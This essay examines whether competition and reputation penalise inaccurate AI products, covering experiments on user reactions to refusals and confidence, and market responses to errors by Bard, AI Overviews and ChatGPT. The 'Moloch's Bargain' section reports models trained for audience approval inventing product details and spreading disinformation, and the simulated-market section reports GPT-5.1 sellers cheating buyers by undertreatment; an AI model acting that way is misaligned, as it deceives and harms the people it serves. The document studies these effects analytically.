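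In the later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence more than outweighed this, so modesty gave advisers no advantage. In their third study, Radzevick and Moore found that competition still drove overconfidence when some advisers were better than others, though one might have hoped that differences in quality would help the good advisers win on merit.

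Eight rounds is a short record, which may partly excuse the buyers. An adviser who is right 40% of the time will match or beat the record of one who is right 60% of the time in about 28% of eight-round games. A longer record should help, but people do not always use it well. In an experiment described by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, people predicted the price of a fictitious stock with help from financial advisers. Some advisers did better than chance, some no better, and some worse. Participants met each adviser several times and still followed the advice more than its accuracy warranted. The researchers traced this to two biases. People expected too much of the advisers at the beginning, then interpreted the results as confirming those expectations.

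People tend to treat confident advisers as more accurate, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Moore said that following the most confident person often makes sense because precision and expertise tend to go together, according to a copy of the New Scientist report on the blog Subrealism (2009). But sellers who know that buyers rely on confidence can fake it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) distinguish two sources of overconfident advice. Advisers, like everyone else, are prone to overrate their own estimates, but recent research suggests that some also exaggerate knowingly, because they expect to benefit or fear that admitting uncertainty will hurt them. That fear motivated the Weather Channel scientist who thought an unbiased rain forecast would cause trouble.

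These studies are the best evidence on this subject that competition itself, rather than a shared technology or a general wish to please, makes sellers overstate what they know. However, they involve human volunteers in a short game, and buyers can learn the true weight soon after the purchase. Buyers would presumably punish overconfidence even less with credence goods, such as medical or legal answers, which are hard to judge even after purchase.

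### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for a similar effect in language models. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read both, wrote their thoughts and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

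After training the models, El and Zou used another AI model, GPT-4o, to check whether each message made claims its source did not support. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training with text feedback, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which appeared nowhere in the product description.

The table shows results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

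| | Gain | Messages with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six rows, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's abstract makes the increases sound larger than they were. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% is a relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the share was 2.54% both before and after training. The 188.6% rise in disinformation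 on social media is much better supported. The number of posts rose from about 17 to 49, and all three runs gave similar results. However, Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57 while its posts became more popular.

The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters' life stories with details such as age, education and income, the gains in popularity were as large or larger. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average across both models and training methods, but election disinformation did not.

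When El and Zou showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the same share as the simulated people had. But this does not show that people rewarded the false claims. Three pitches in every thousand became false during training. Even if those pitches had then won all of their contests instead of half, the overall win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, and the actual gain was 5.9. Nearly all of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. False claims therefore look more like a by-product of training for approval than the reason it succeeded.

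The simulation had no way to penalise a false claim, which corresponds to a reputational penalty of zero in the launch game. The simulated buyers saw only the two pitches, not the product description, and they never received the product or bought again. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about competition than the paper's title suggests. The two competing messages came from the same model, and the experiment had no condition without competition, whereas Radzevick and Moore's work included one. A monopolist that trained its chatbot on customers' preferences could produce the same result. El and Zou found that OpenAI's service for customising its models rejected their election material for training, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or for attention on social media.

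### Would users abandon a chatbot that abstains?

Wei Xing, who criticised Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise wrong answers, predicted in 2025 that a chatbot that abstained on 30% of questions would soon lose its users. This prediction is not a finding, but it is probably the main commercial objection to abstention.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest available test. They recruited 599 Americans in February 2026 and showed each of them 18 questions, each with one response from an AI system. The questions were general, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it or what happens to someone who swallows gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true answer and a deliberately false one to each question in advance.

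One group saw no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals among the 18 responses (11%), and two more saw four (22%). At each of these refusal rates, the system told one group only that it was unable to answer, and told the other group also that it had not found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining responses were true and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings, with the last column weighted by how many responses of each kind a group saw.

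| | True answers | False answers | Refusals | All 18 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No refusals** | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| **Two, unexplained** | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| **Two, explained** | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| **Four, unexplained** | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| **Four, explained** | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

People liked true answers best, then false ones, then refusals. They preferred a false answer to none even though they suspected something was wrong. They rated the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for true ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent.

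Average satisfaction was slightly lower with a few explained refusals (3.21) than with none (3.38), a difference that was barely statistically significant. Four unexplained refusals lowered it by nearly half a point. If people rated responses the same way at Xing's 30% refusal rate, the average would be about 2.7, roughly two-thirds of a point below that of a system that always answered.

At the end, participants rated the whole system rather than single responses. The 13 items included whether it was competent, trustworthy and useful and whether they intended to use it again. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher on average than the ones that did, and the data are hard to reconcile with a gap of more than about 0.3 points. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people judged a system that withheld its uncertain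 predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as one that predicted every case.

This counts against Xing's prediction, though not decisively. The highest refusal rate was 22%, and a session lasted about 17 minutes. Participants had nothing at stake, since they received a flat fee of $2.94 and had not chosen the questions, and they could not take an unanswered question to another chatbot. Someone who needs an answer might be angrier about a refusal, or more grateful to learn that the system did not know. A refusal in the experiment also gave participants nothing else to use, whereas a search engine that withholds its AI summary still shows the ordinary results, which should make abstention less annoying.

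Nahar and colleagues also measured each participant's need for cognitive closure, meaning how strongly they disliked uncertainty and ambiguity. People with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the systems that did. They were also somewhat worse than others at distinguishing true answers from false ones. If chatbots competed for users by how often they answered, the ones that guessed most would tend to attract people who were less able to recognize false answers.

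Participants' ratings didn't match their principles. When asked afterwards, they agreed strongly that it was more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information, with an average of 4.1 out of 5. A company that surveyed its customers would find that they say they want an honest chatbot but give its refusals low ratings.

### What the ratings would teach a model

Developers train their models on people's preferences between responses, so these preferences matter even if no user stops using the product. Nahar and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One response is State College, which is wrong, and the other is a statement that the system isn't confident enough to answer. A user may suspect that State College is wrong and still prefer it because it is at least an answer. A model trained on such preferences would learn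 to guess rather than decline to answer.

In the table, a true answer earned about 2.5 more points of satisfaction than an unexplained refusal, and a false answer about 1.7 more, so a false answer earned roughly two-thirds as much credit as a true one. Even right-or-wrong benchmarks are stricter, since they give a false answer no more credit than a refusal. A model scored by the participants' ratings would do better to guess than to refuse without explanation, however unlikely it was to be right.

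In the experiment, refusals replaced true and false answers in equal numbers. A well-calibrated system would mostly decline questions it was going to get wrong, so its refusals should reduce satisfaction less. But even if a system with nine true and nine false answers declined four of the false ones and none of the true ones, average satisfaction would still fall from 3.38 to about 2.99. Refusals would be worthwhile only if people disliked false answers much more than they did, or if the system gained something in return, such as greater trust in its remaining answers.

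Nahar and colleagues found no evidence that people rate a system's answers as more accurate when it refuses some questions. Participants gave true answers an average accuracy rating of 3.98 when they came from the system that never refused, and between 3.86 and 3.92 when they came from the four systems that sometimes did. Ratings of false answers also hardly differed. Participants did not think the refusing systems were more confident in the answers they gave. They took a refusal to mean that the system was unsure about that one question, and did not conclude that it was more selective about the others.

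The main commercial reward a company could get from having its chatbot decline some questions is greater trust in the remaining answers. For example, one chatbot might answer all of 100 questions and get 80 right. A more careful version might decline 20 of them and get 76 of the other 80 right, so 95% of its answers are correct instead of 80%. If users recognise the improvement, they can rely on the careful version for work they would not have given to the first, and might pay more for it. If they don't, the company has withheld 20 answers, four of them correct, and gained nothing in return.

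The participants' judgement was correct, however. Half of the refusing systems' answers were false, the same share as for the system that never refused. Participants also received no feedback that could have taught them a system's record. The experiment therefore shows that refusals alone do not persuade people that a system is careful. It did not test whether people would overlook a real improvement that they could see, for example in a published error rate or over months of use.

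### Hedged, plain and insistent answers

A chatbot can also admit doubt without declining to answer. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested how tone changes the effect of an answer. Their 304 participants judged factual claims and statements of opinion on a slider from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI response. Each response had a low-confidence version with phrases such as "I'm not sure", a high-confidence version with words such as "undoubtedly", and a medium-confidence version with neither.

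Medium-confidence responses changed people's beliefs the most, moving them an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position, compared with 13.2 for high-confidence responses and 10.6 for low-confidence ones. Compared with low confidence, medium confidence also made people more likely to switch sides, while high confidence had no significant effect.

"Medium confidence" here means a plain statement with no sign of doubt, which is how the language model wrote by default, before the researchers asked for hedges or emphasis. The result therefore doesn't show that admitting doubt makes an answer more persuasive. Responses that admitted doubt were the least persuasive of the three types, and people moved away from the AI's position after 23% of them, compared with about 18% of the others. The lesson for a company is to avoid sounding boastful, which it can do without disclosing any uncertainty.

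Wu and colleagues also found that adding facts, statistics and named sources made responses more persuasive. Detail can convey confidence as effectively as tone, as in AccuWeather's long-range forecasts.

In the fact-checking half of the experiment, the AI was always right, so hedging led people to discount good information. With a less reliable system, hedging might protect people from wrong answers. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on such answers. Hedging is useful if it appears mainly on wrong answers, but the chatbots in the medical tests did not hedge that selectively.

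Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation involved little uncertainty, which makes sense because high confidence is reasonable there. A company that sells to careful buyers may therefore have less to gain from overstating its confidence than one that sells to the general public.

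### Users who stop saying "I don't know"

Confident answers also affect how willing people are to admit their own ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that are rarely described in online text so that the chatbot would get them wrong, and it nearly always did.

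In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the chatbot declined 6%. When Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a third experiment, among people with no money at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

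Three of the experiments also tested whether people would be more careful if errors cost them money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the version that reminded people of these stakes before every question, those with access to AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when they had no money at stake. They also gave more correct answers (16% instead of 11%) and declined more questions (8% instead of 2%), but people without AI declined 41% under the same stakes. By these figures, a participant with access to AI lost more than 35 cents on average over the six questions, while declining all of them would have cost nothing.

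In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summary above Google's search results, and it still made people less cautious. The share of questions they declined fell from 35% without AI to 1% with it when no money was at stake, and from 39% to 7% when money was at stake.

The researchers picked questions that the chatbot would fail, so the results do not show that AI makes people less accurate in general. They found that stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered correctly except on the hardest question. People who have found chatbots reliable on other subjects have a reason to accept their answers on films too, but the participants wrongly assumed that this reliability extended to details that were probably not described in the chatbot's training data. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people would have remained more cautious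 if the chatbot had sometimes declined to answer.

The effect on confidence makes it harder for competition to reward a reliable product. A user who feels 76% sure of an answer has little reason to check it, complain about it or look for a chatbot that would have declined to answer. Stakes of 10 cents made people with AI somewhat more careful, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it. Some people fail to check even when the stakes are much higher, as the lawyers who filed unchecked citations did.

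## What users, buyers and investors did after public errors

Several AI products have made well-publicised errors since 2023. Market data can show whether customers then cancelled subscriptions or investors sold shares, which experiments with volunteers cannot. There are plenty of data, but the firms themselves publish much of them, and hardly any separate the reaction to errors from the effects of other events at the time, so the size of the reputational penalty is hard to measure.

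### The Bard error and Alphabet's share price

Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, showed a false answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Its shares fell by as much as 9% that day, on nearly three times the usual trading volume, according to Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after AI Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023). The $100 billion loss is the best-known estimate of a penalty for a public error.

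The timing is some evidence that the error caused the fall. Google published the answer on Monday. *Google ChatGPT Rival Bard Flubs Fact About NASA's Webb Space Telescope* reports that astrophysicists pointed out the mistake on Twitter and that New Scientist covered it on Wednesday, so the shares fell when the error became news. But Google also held an AI presentation that day, and Reuters attributed the fall partly to the presentation's failure to impress and to worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. The Conversation noted that Microsoft's shares rose 3% on its plans to build ChatGPT into Bing and Office. Alphabet's shares had gained 15% since the start of the year, so some investors may have been ready to sell.

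The two explanations give a firm opposite incentives. If investors were punishing a false answer, Google should have tested Bard for longer. If they feared that Google had fallen behind, they would have punished a delay too, and Google should have tried to catch up. In the launch game, that fear is a penalty for holding back. Google opened Bard to the public about six weeks after the false answer.

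The shares fell again at Thursday's opening, but by mid-May they were worth more than before the error. Investors had three months of other news to go on by then, so the recovery doesn't show when they forgave the mistake, or whether they ever cared much about it. A proper test would look at many dates on which AI errors became news and compare each firm's share price with the price predicted from the wider market's movement that day. One company's fall, on a day with other major news, is weak evidence that investors penalize unreliability and somewhat better evidence that they were worried about Microsoft.

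### AI Overviews after May 2024 and January 2026

Google's search summaries drew bad publicity twice, for answers about rocks and glue in May 2024 and after an investigation of their health advice in January 2026. Their audience grew after both. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2024), said in October 2024 that the summaries would reach more than a billion people a month. The figure was 1.5 billion in May 2025 and later 2 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Google's AI Overviews have 2B monthly users, AI Mode 100M*. By May 2026 it was over 2.5 billion, Fortune (2026) reported.

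These figures count the people to whom Google shows a summary, and Google chooses who sees one. It announced the first billion users in the week it began extending the feature to more than a hundred new countries and territories. Someone who distrusts the summaries and always scrolls past them presumably still counts as a user.

Search revenue is a better measure, because people who stopped trusting Google could search elsewhere. The table shows year-over-year growth in search revenue for each quarter.

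| Quarter | Growth in search revenue |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 17% |
| January–March 2026 (health investigation) | 19% |
| April–June 2026 | 17% |
| July–September 2026 | 12% |

The first figure comes from *Q4 earnings call* (Pichai), the second from *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), and the third from *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). In the Q1 2026 call, Pichai also said that the number of searches was at an all-time high.

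The slowdown in revenue growth since the spring is probably not a delayed penalty for the errors. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the 12% figure along with Pichai's statement that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, so revenue growth evidently slowed while people searched more. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google partly attributes the slowdown to earning less from AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

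Even a rising number of searches is ambiguous, because people who get a bad answer may ask again. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) models such retries for AI services. If users repeat a question until they are satisfied, each question takes an average of 1.11 searches (1/0.9) when one answer in ten fails, and 1.25 when one in five fails. Doubling the failure rate from 10% to 20% would therefore raise the number of searches by 12.5%, even if users had no more questions than before. The effect in practice depends on how strongly users react to quality, and the model's figures for that are assumptions, such as a sensitivity of 0.8 for casual users and 2.5 for specialists.

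A drop in searches on just one subject would also be hard to see in the totals. If 5% of searches were about health (a share chosen for illustration) and people made a fifth fewer of them after January, total searches would fall by 1%. That could easily go unnoticed in a business growing by 17% a year. So the figures rule out people leaving Google in large numbers, but not a loss of trust in its medical answers.

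### ChatGPT after the triage test

The main published figure for health questions put to ChatGPT is still the 40 million daily users that OpenAI reported around the time of the triage test. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) describes them as American adults, but the figure is probably worldwide, since one in seven American adults is unlikely to ask about health every day. A comparison with use after the test would need a later count made in the same way.

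ChatGPT as a whole lost share to its competitors that spring. According to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, the audience measurement company Comscore found that ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. The triage test was published between those dates, but it would be rash to link it to the decline, since people use ChatGPT for far more than health. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, attributes the change to consumers trying other products and building them into their routines. A second firm, Sensor Tower, put ChatGPT's share of the market at 46.4% by early summer. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), a Russian report on Sensor Tower's figures, lists reasons that include trust in the brand, Gemini's integration with other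 Google products, and irritation at the advertisements in ChatGPT. Trust in a brand might include a reputation for accuracy, but the report doesn't separate the two.

A smaller share does not necessarily mean less use either. ChatGPT received more prompts in June than in January if the total across all seven assistants grew by more than 40%, since 50% of 140 equals 70% of 100. Hale (2026) noted in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users.

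### Do the models that guess less gain users?

By autumn 2026, Google's chatbot had been gaining users for a year and its newest models guessed far less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but the recorded gain is not evidence that users reward restraint. Comscore's figures end in June, and the first of the low-guessing Gemini 4 models came out in October. When the period in which Gemini gained 13 percentage points began, Google's leading model was Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hallucination rate of 88% and guessed more than ChatGPT. Users were also leaving ChatGPT for Anthropic's Claude, which guessed less.

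The autumn figures can't yet show whether restraint attracts customers, because few people could use the new models. Rijo reports that free Gemini accounts were cut back to Google's Flash-Lite model from 9 October, that Gemini 4 Argon was available to consumers only on paid plans, and that Google at first restricted Gemini 4 Carbon to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. Most of the Gemini app's billion users had therefore never used the models with hallucination rates of 4% and 11%. The app had also grown by only about 5% in the three months to late October, compared with 54% over the year. Paid subscriptions in 2027 would be a better test.

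### What business buyers pay for

Companies that build AI into their software should be harder to fool than consumers, because they can test several models on their own work and switch between them. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how these companies choose models. Most of the data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, and the rest came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

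The leading model on OpenRouter usually keeps its position for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. A developer whose models disappointed its customers could therefore lose them. But a new model seldom takes users from another company's models. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly replaced older versions of Sonnet, and MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* summarises the research similarly. On Azure, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work.

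The study also estimates that when a provider raises its price by 10%, use of the model through that provider falls by about 11%. Its method could not produce a matching estimate for false answers, because it compares providers that sell the same open model on the same day. This prevents differences in model quality from distorting the result, but it also means the model is equally prone to hallucinate whichever provider sells it. To measure how buyers respond to hallucinations, researchers would have to compare different models, which also differ in speed, price, brand and ability.

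The study's measure of quality also does not capture whether a model holds back an answer when it is unsure. The study uses an early version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which averaged eight benchmarks and did not yet include the firm's test of guessing.

One result suggests that buyers pay for something like reliability. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, but by December 2025 they had only a quarter of the use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's own data, concludes that customers will pay more for a model that is significantly better or "has a trust advantage", and that developers hesitate to rely on cheap models that are not quite dependable. Demirer and colleagues are more cautious. The gap could also come from abilities that benchmarks miss, worries about privacy or better customer support.

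Prices by subject, however, suggest that buyers do not pay more where errors do more harm. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million words or word fragments of input for search engine optimisation (getting web pages ranked higher) and $0.16 for legal work. Some of the legal work may be bulk sorting of documents, for which a cheap model is good enough, so this is also only weak evidence.

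Surveys of why organisations change supplier give little evidence of how they respond to errors. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of teams had switched in the past year, and performance mattered more to them than price. But "performance" could mean fewer false answers or simply more right ones.

The legal publishers would be the best case to study, because the Stanford test measured their tools' error rates and their customers are professionals. RELX, which owns LexisNexis, reported underlying revenue growth of 7% in its legal division for 2024, the year of the test, up from 6% the year before. Its customers evidently did not leave in large numbers. But the division mostly sells access to databases that lawyers need whether or not they trust the chatbot, so a firm that stopped using Lexis+ AI could well have kept paying for the rest. Renewal rates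 for the AI tools alone, before and after May 2024, would be far more informative.

### A company that advertises its accuracy

The Weather Company prominently advertises its reliability, which would be pointless if no buyer cared about it. Its brochure *All forecasts are not created equal* (2025) describes the company as the world's most accurate forecaster, nearly four times as likely to be the most accurate as its closest competitor. The ranking comes from ForecastWatch, which compared more than 600 million forecasts from 25 providers. The brochure is aimed largely at businesses such as airlines and broadcasters, which lose money when a forecast is wrong and find out within days.

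The Weather Company commissioned the ranking and would hardly have paid for it if it had expected to lose. The headline figure measures how often the company comes first, not by how much. A forecaster that wins 40% of comparisons by a tenth of a degree is four times as likely to win as one that wins 10%, but its customers would not notice the difference. Still, the company found it worthwhile to pay an outsider to score its product against named competitors. Such advertising is possible only because forecasts can be scored cheaply and soon after they are made.

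### Apple withdraws its news summaries

In January 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries of notifications from news and entertainment apps on iPhones. The previous month, a summary under the BBC's name had falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called on Apple to remove the feature. Apple first promised only to label the summaries more clearly, but suspended them after more false headlines, including one that announced the winner of the world darts championship before the final. It brought them back later that year with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

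Publishers seem to have forced the withdrawal. No regulator had ordered it, and users had little leverage because hardly anyone changes phone over a faulty notification. Many users may not have known that the summaries were false. The BBC knew at once because it had written the original headlines. It also had a strong motive to object, since readers would blame it for the error. Most AI answers have no such third party. When a chatbot gives bad advice about asthma in its own name, no outside organisation both sees the answer and risks its reputation.

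The episode is also evidence that companies can withdraw such features despite competition. Apple suspended its news summaries even though it was widely seen as behind in AI at the time. It gave up very little, however, because news summaries were a minor part of the phone and it kept summarizing notifications from other apps.

### Reputation in a simulated market

Simulations let researchers observe how sellers would behave if buyers could not tell them apart, which is hidden in real markets. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the credence-goods market of Dulleck and colleagues with language models in place of people. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers over 16 rounds. As in the original, only the sellers knew whether a buyer had a serious problem that needed the expensive treatment or a minor one that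 needed the cheap treatment. Buyers whose problems went unsolved still paid but got nothing in return.

In half of the markets, sellers kept the same name throughout, so buyers could avoid a seller that had let them down. In the other half, the names changed every round. Erlei and Meub also varied the sellers' and buyers' instructions. The table gives the share of serious problems that sellers undertreated and the buyers' average profit per round. A buyer who stayed out of the market earned 1.6.

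| | Undertreated, without → with reputation | Buyer's profit, without → with reputation |
|---|---|---|
| **People (2011 experiment)** | 73% → 64% | 1.2 → 0.9 |
| **GPT-5.1, no stated goal** | 100% → 87% | 1.6 → 2.9 |
| **GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own profit** | 100% → 100% | 2.5 → 0.9 |
| **GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness** | 2% → 5% | 5.6 → 4.4 |

Reputation had a modest effect at best, much smaller than that of the instructions, and buyers were worse off with it in three of the four rows. Erlei and Meub explain that the artificial buyers chose mainly by price and kept returning to cheap sellers that had cheated them, so dishonest sellers had little to lose.

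The buyers' behaviour limits what the simulation can show about people, who resent being cheated and sometimes refuse a bargain on principle. Like the original experiment, the simulation left out public information about sellers. But the simulation made it easier for reputation to work in another way, because buyers saw their earnings after every round and could tell when a treatment had failed, which users of legal or medical chatbots often cannot do.

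In the human markets where buyers could also verify which treatment they had received, undertreatment fell from 53% without reputation to 36% with it, a larger drop than the nine points in the table. Reputation may work better when buyers can base it on something they have verified. But GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal undertreated nearly every serious problem even in markets with both verification and reputation.

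### Why rising use can hide a penalty

Nearly every AI product in these cases had more users after its errors than before. The errors may still have greatly reduced the number of users, because nobody can observe how many each product would have had without them. AI Overviews grew from 2 billion users to 2.5 billion. If it would have reached 2.6 billion without the bad publicity, Google lost 100 million users to the errors, but the published figures would not show that loss.

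When only one firm makes errors, market share can show whether they slowed its growth, because its competitors' growth indicates roughly how fast it would have grown without them. This comparison fails when all the firms make similar errors. People who stop using chatbots altogether are not counted in any firm's share, and users who switch from one unreliable product to another do not show how much demand there is for a reliable one.

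A user who stays after a false answer may have noticed it and decided that the product was still worth using, which is no cause for alarm. The user may also have believed the answer, and so stayed without taking the error into account. Usage figures are identical in both cases, but the remedies differ, because telling users about errors would change behaviour only in the second.

### A study that could settle it

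A company such as Google could separate the two cases with an experiment on its own users, without creating any new errors. Graders would check a large sample of past answers to find users who had received a false one. The company would send a correction to a random half of these users, then compare how often each half came back, asked about the same subject, and opened the sources. To measure how much of the effect came from the message itself, the company would also take a random sample of users who had received correct answers and tell half of them that their answer had been checked and confirmed.

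If the corrected users behaved like the uncorrected ones, people would be forgiving errors they knew about. If they left or became more careful, the low penalty seen so far would owe a good deal to ignorance. Suppose that 80% of users normally return within a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 79%, using the conventional 5% significance level, the company would need about

$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.01^2} \approx 25{,}000$$

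people in each half. Detecting a fall a tenth as large would take about 2.5 million, or a thousandth of the audience for AI Overviews. The main cost would be the grading, since someone has to find the false answers first.

A second experiment would measure whether greater reliability attracts users. The company would give random groups of users different confidence thresholds for at least six months and tell some of them their version's error rate. An outside audience-measurement panel would need to record whether people took unanswered questions to a competitor, which the company cannot see itself. This would test the commercial objection to abstention under real competition, using questions people chose and cared about.

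Outsiders could run a rougher version of a company's own experiment with a panel that records individual searches. They could compare how health questions changed after January 2026 with how questions changed on subjects that had no scandal. They would make this comparison separately for people who had and had not visited a news page about the scandal. Readers of such stories differ from other people, so the result would be less certain than the company's experiment, but it would be better evidence than a count of monthly users.

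## Rules on disclosing accuracy and penalties for false claims

If companies published how often their products were wrong, buyers would not need experiments or court cases to find out. A company with an unusually accurate product has a reason to publish. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that this motive could lead nearly every seller to disclose its quality, even if no law required it. Sellers of AI answers mostly have not done so, and the law makes up for only part of what they leave out.

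### How silence comes to signal the worst

Suppose three companies sell legal chatbots that answer 90%, 70% and 50% of questions correctly. Buyers would pay $30 a month for the best, $20 for the middle one and $10 for the worst, but they can't tell which is which. If none of the companies discloses its accuracy, buyers will pay the average, $20, for any of them.

The best company can do better by proving its 90% accuracy and charging $30. Buyers then know that a silent company must be one of the other two, so they will pay only $15 for its product. The middle company then gains by disclosing too, because it can charge $20. The worst company gets $10 whether or not it discloses, because buyers can work out its quality from its silence.

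The argument works only if companies can't lie. If the worst company could also advertise 90% accuracy, buyers would learn nothing from the figure and the best company couldn't stand out. Rules against false claims therefore protect honest sellers as well as buyers, because they make a true figure worth publishing.

### Why the theory fails for AI answers

Proving accuracy costs money because someone has to grade the answers. If it cost each company $6 per subscriber, the best company would still disclose, since it would keep $24 after paying for the proof, compared with $20 if it stayed silent. The middle company would keep only $14 by disclosing, compared with $15 by staying silent, so only the best would publish its accuracy.

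The theory also assumes a single scale that everybody accepts. AI companies have no such scale, so GPT-6 Astra could have a hallucination rate of 2% in OpenAI's announcement and 51% on Artificial Analysis' test. A company that does badly on one measure can publish its result on another, and buyers who see a good result have no reason to suspect a worse one.

Even with an agreed measure, a chatbot's accuracy varies by type of question. Suppose one legal chatbot is right on 95% of contract questions and 50% of immigration questions, while its rival is right on 75% of both. The first has the better average only if more than about 56% of the questions concern contracts. Each company can therefore truthfully advertise its product as the more accurate one by choosing the mix of questions. The first company's advertised average would also leave out its 50% accuracy on immigration questions, which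 an immigration lawyer would need to know.

A company may also not know its own accuracy. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 that buyers can infer much less from a seller's silence when they can't tell whether it has evidence to disclose. Suppose each company in the example has a 50% chance of having tested its product. A silent company then either hasn't tested its product, which is worth $20 on average, or is hiding results that show its product is the worst. Three quarters of silent companies are untested, so buyers will pay $17.50. A company that knows it has the worst product therefore earns $7.50 more than it would if buyers knew too. Under these conditions, a company with doubts about its product has a reason not to test it.

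Finally, buyers have to assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing, and people often don't. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game in which one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing. That player earned more if the other player guessed high. Players tended to hide low numbers, and the guessers did not lower their guesses enough when the other player said nothing. The guessers knew that the other player was choosing what to reveal, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash probably never considers that the company could have disclosed an error rate.

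### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It can act against an advertising claim if the claim is false or if the company lacked adequate evidence when making it. The second ground is useful for AI because the agency does not have to measure how often a product fails.

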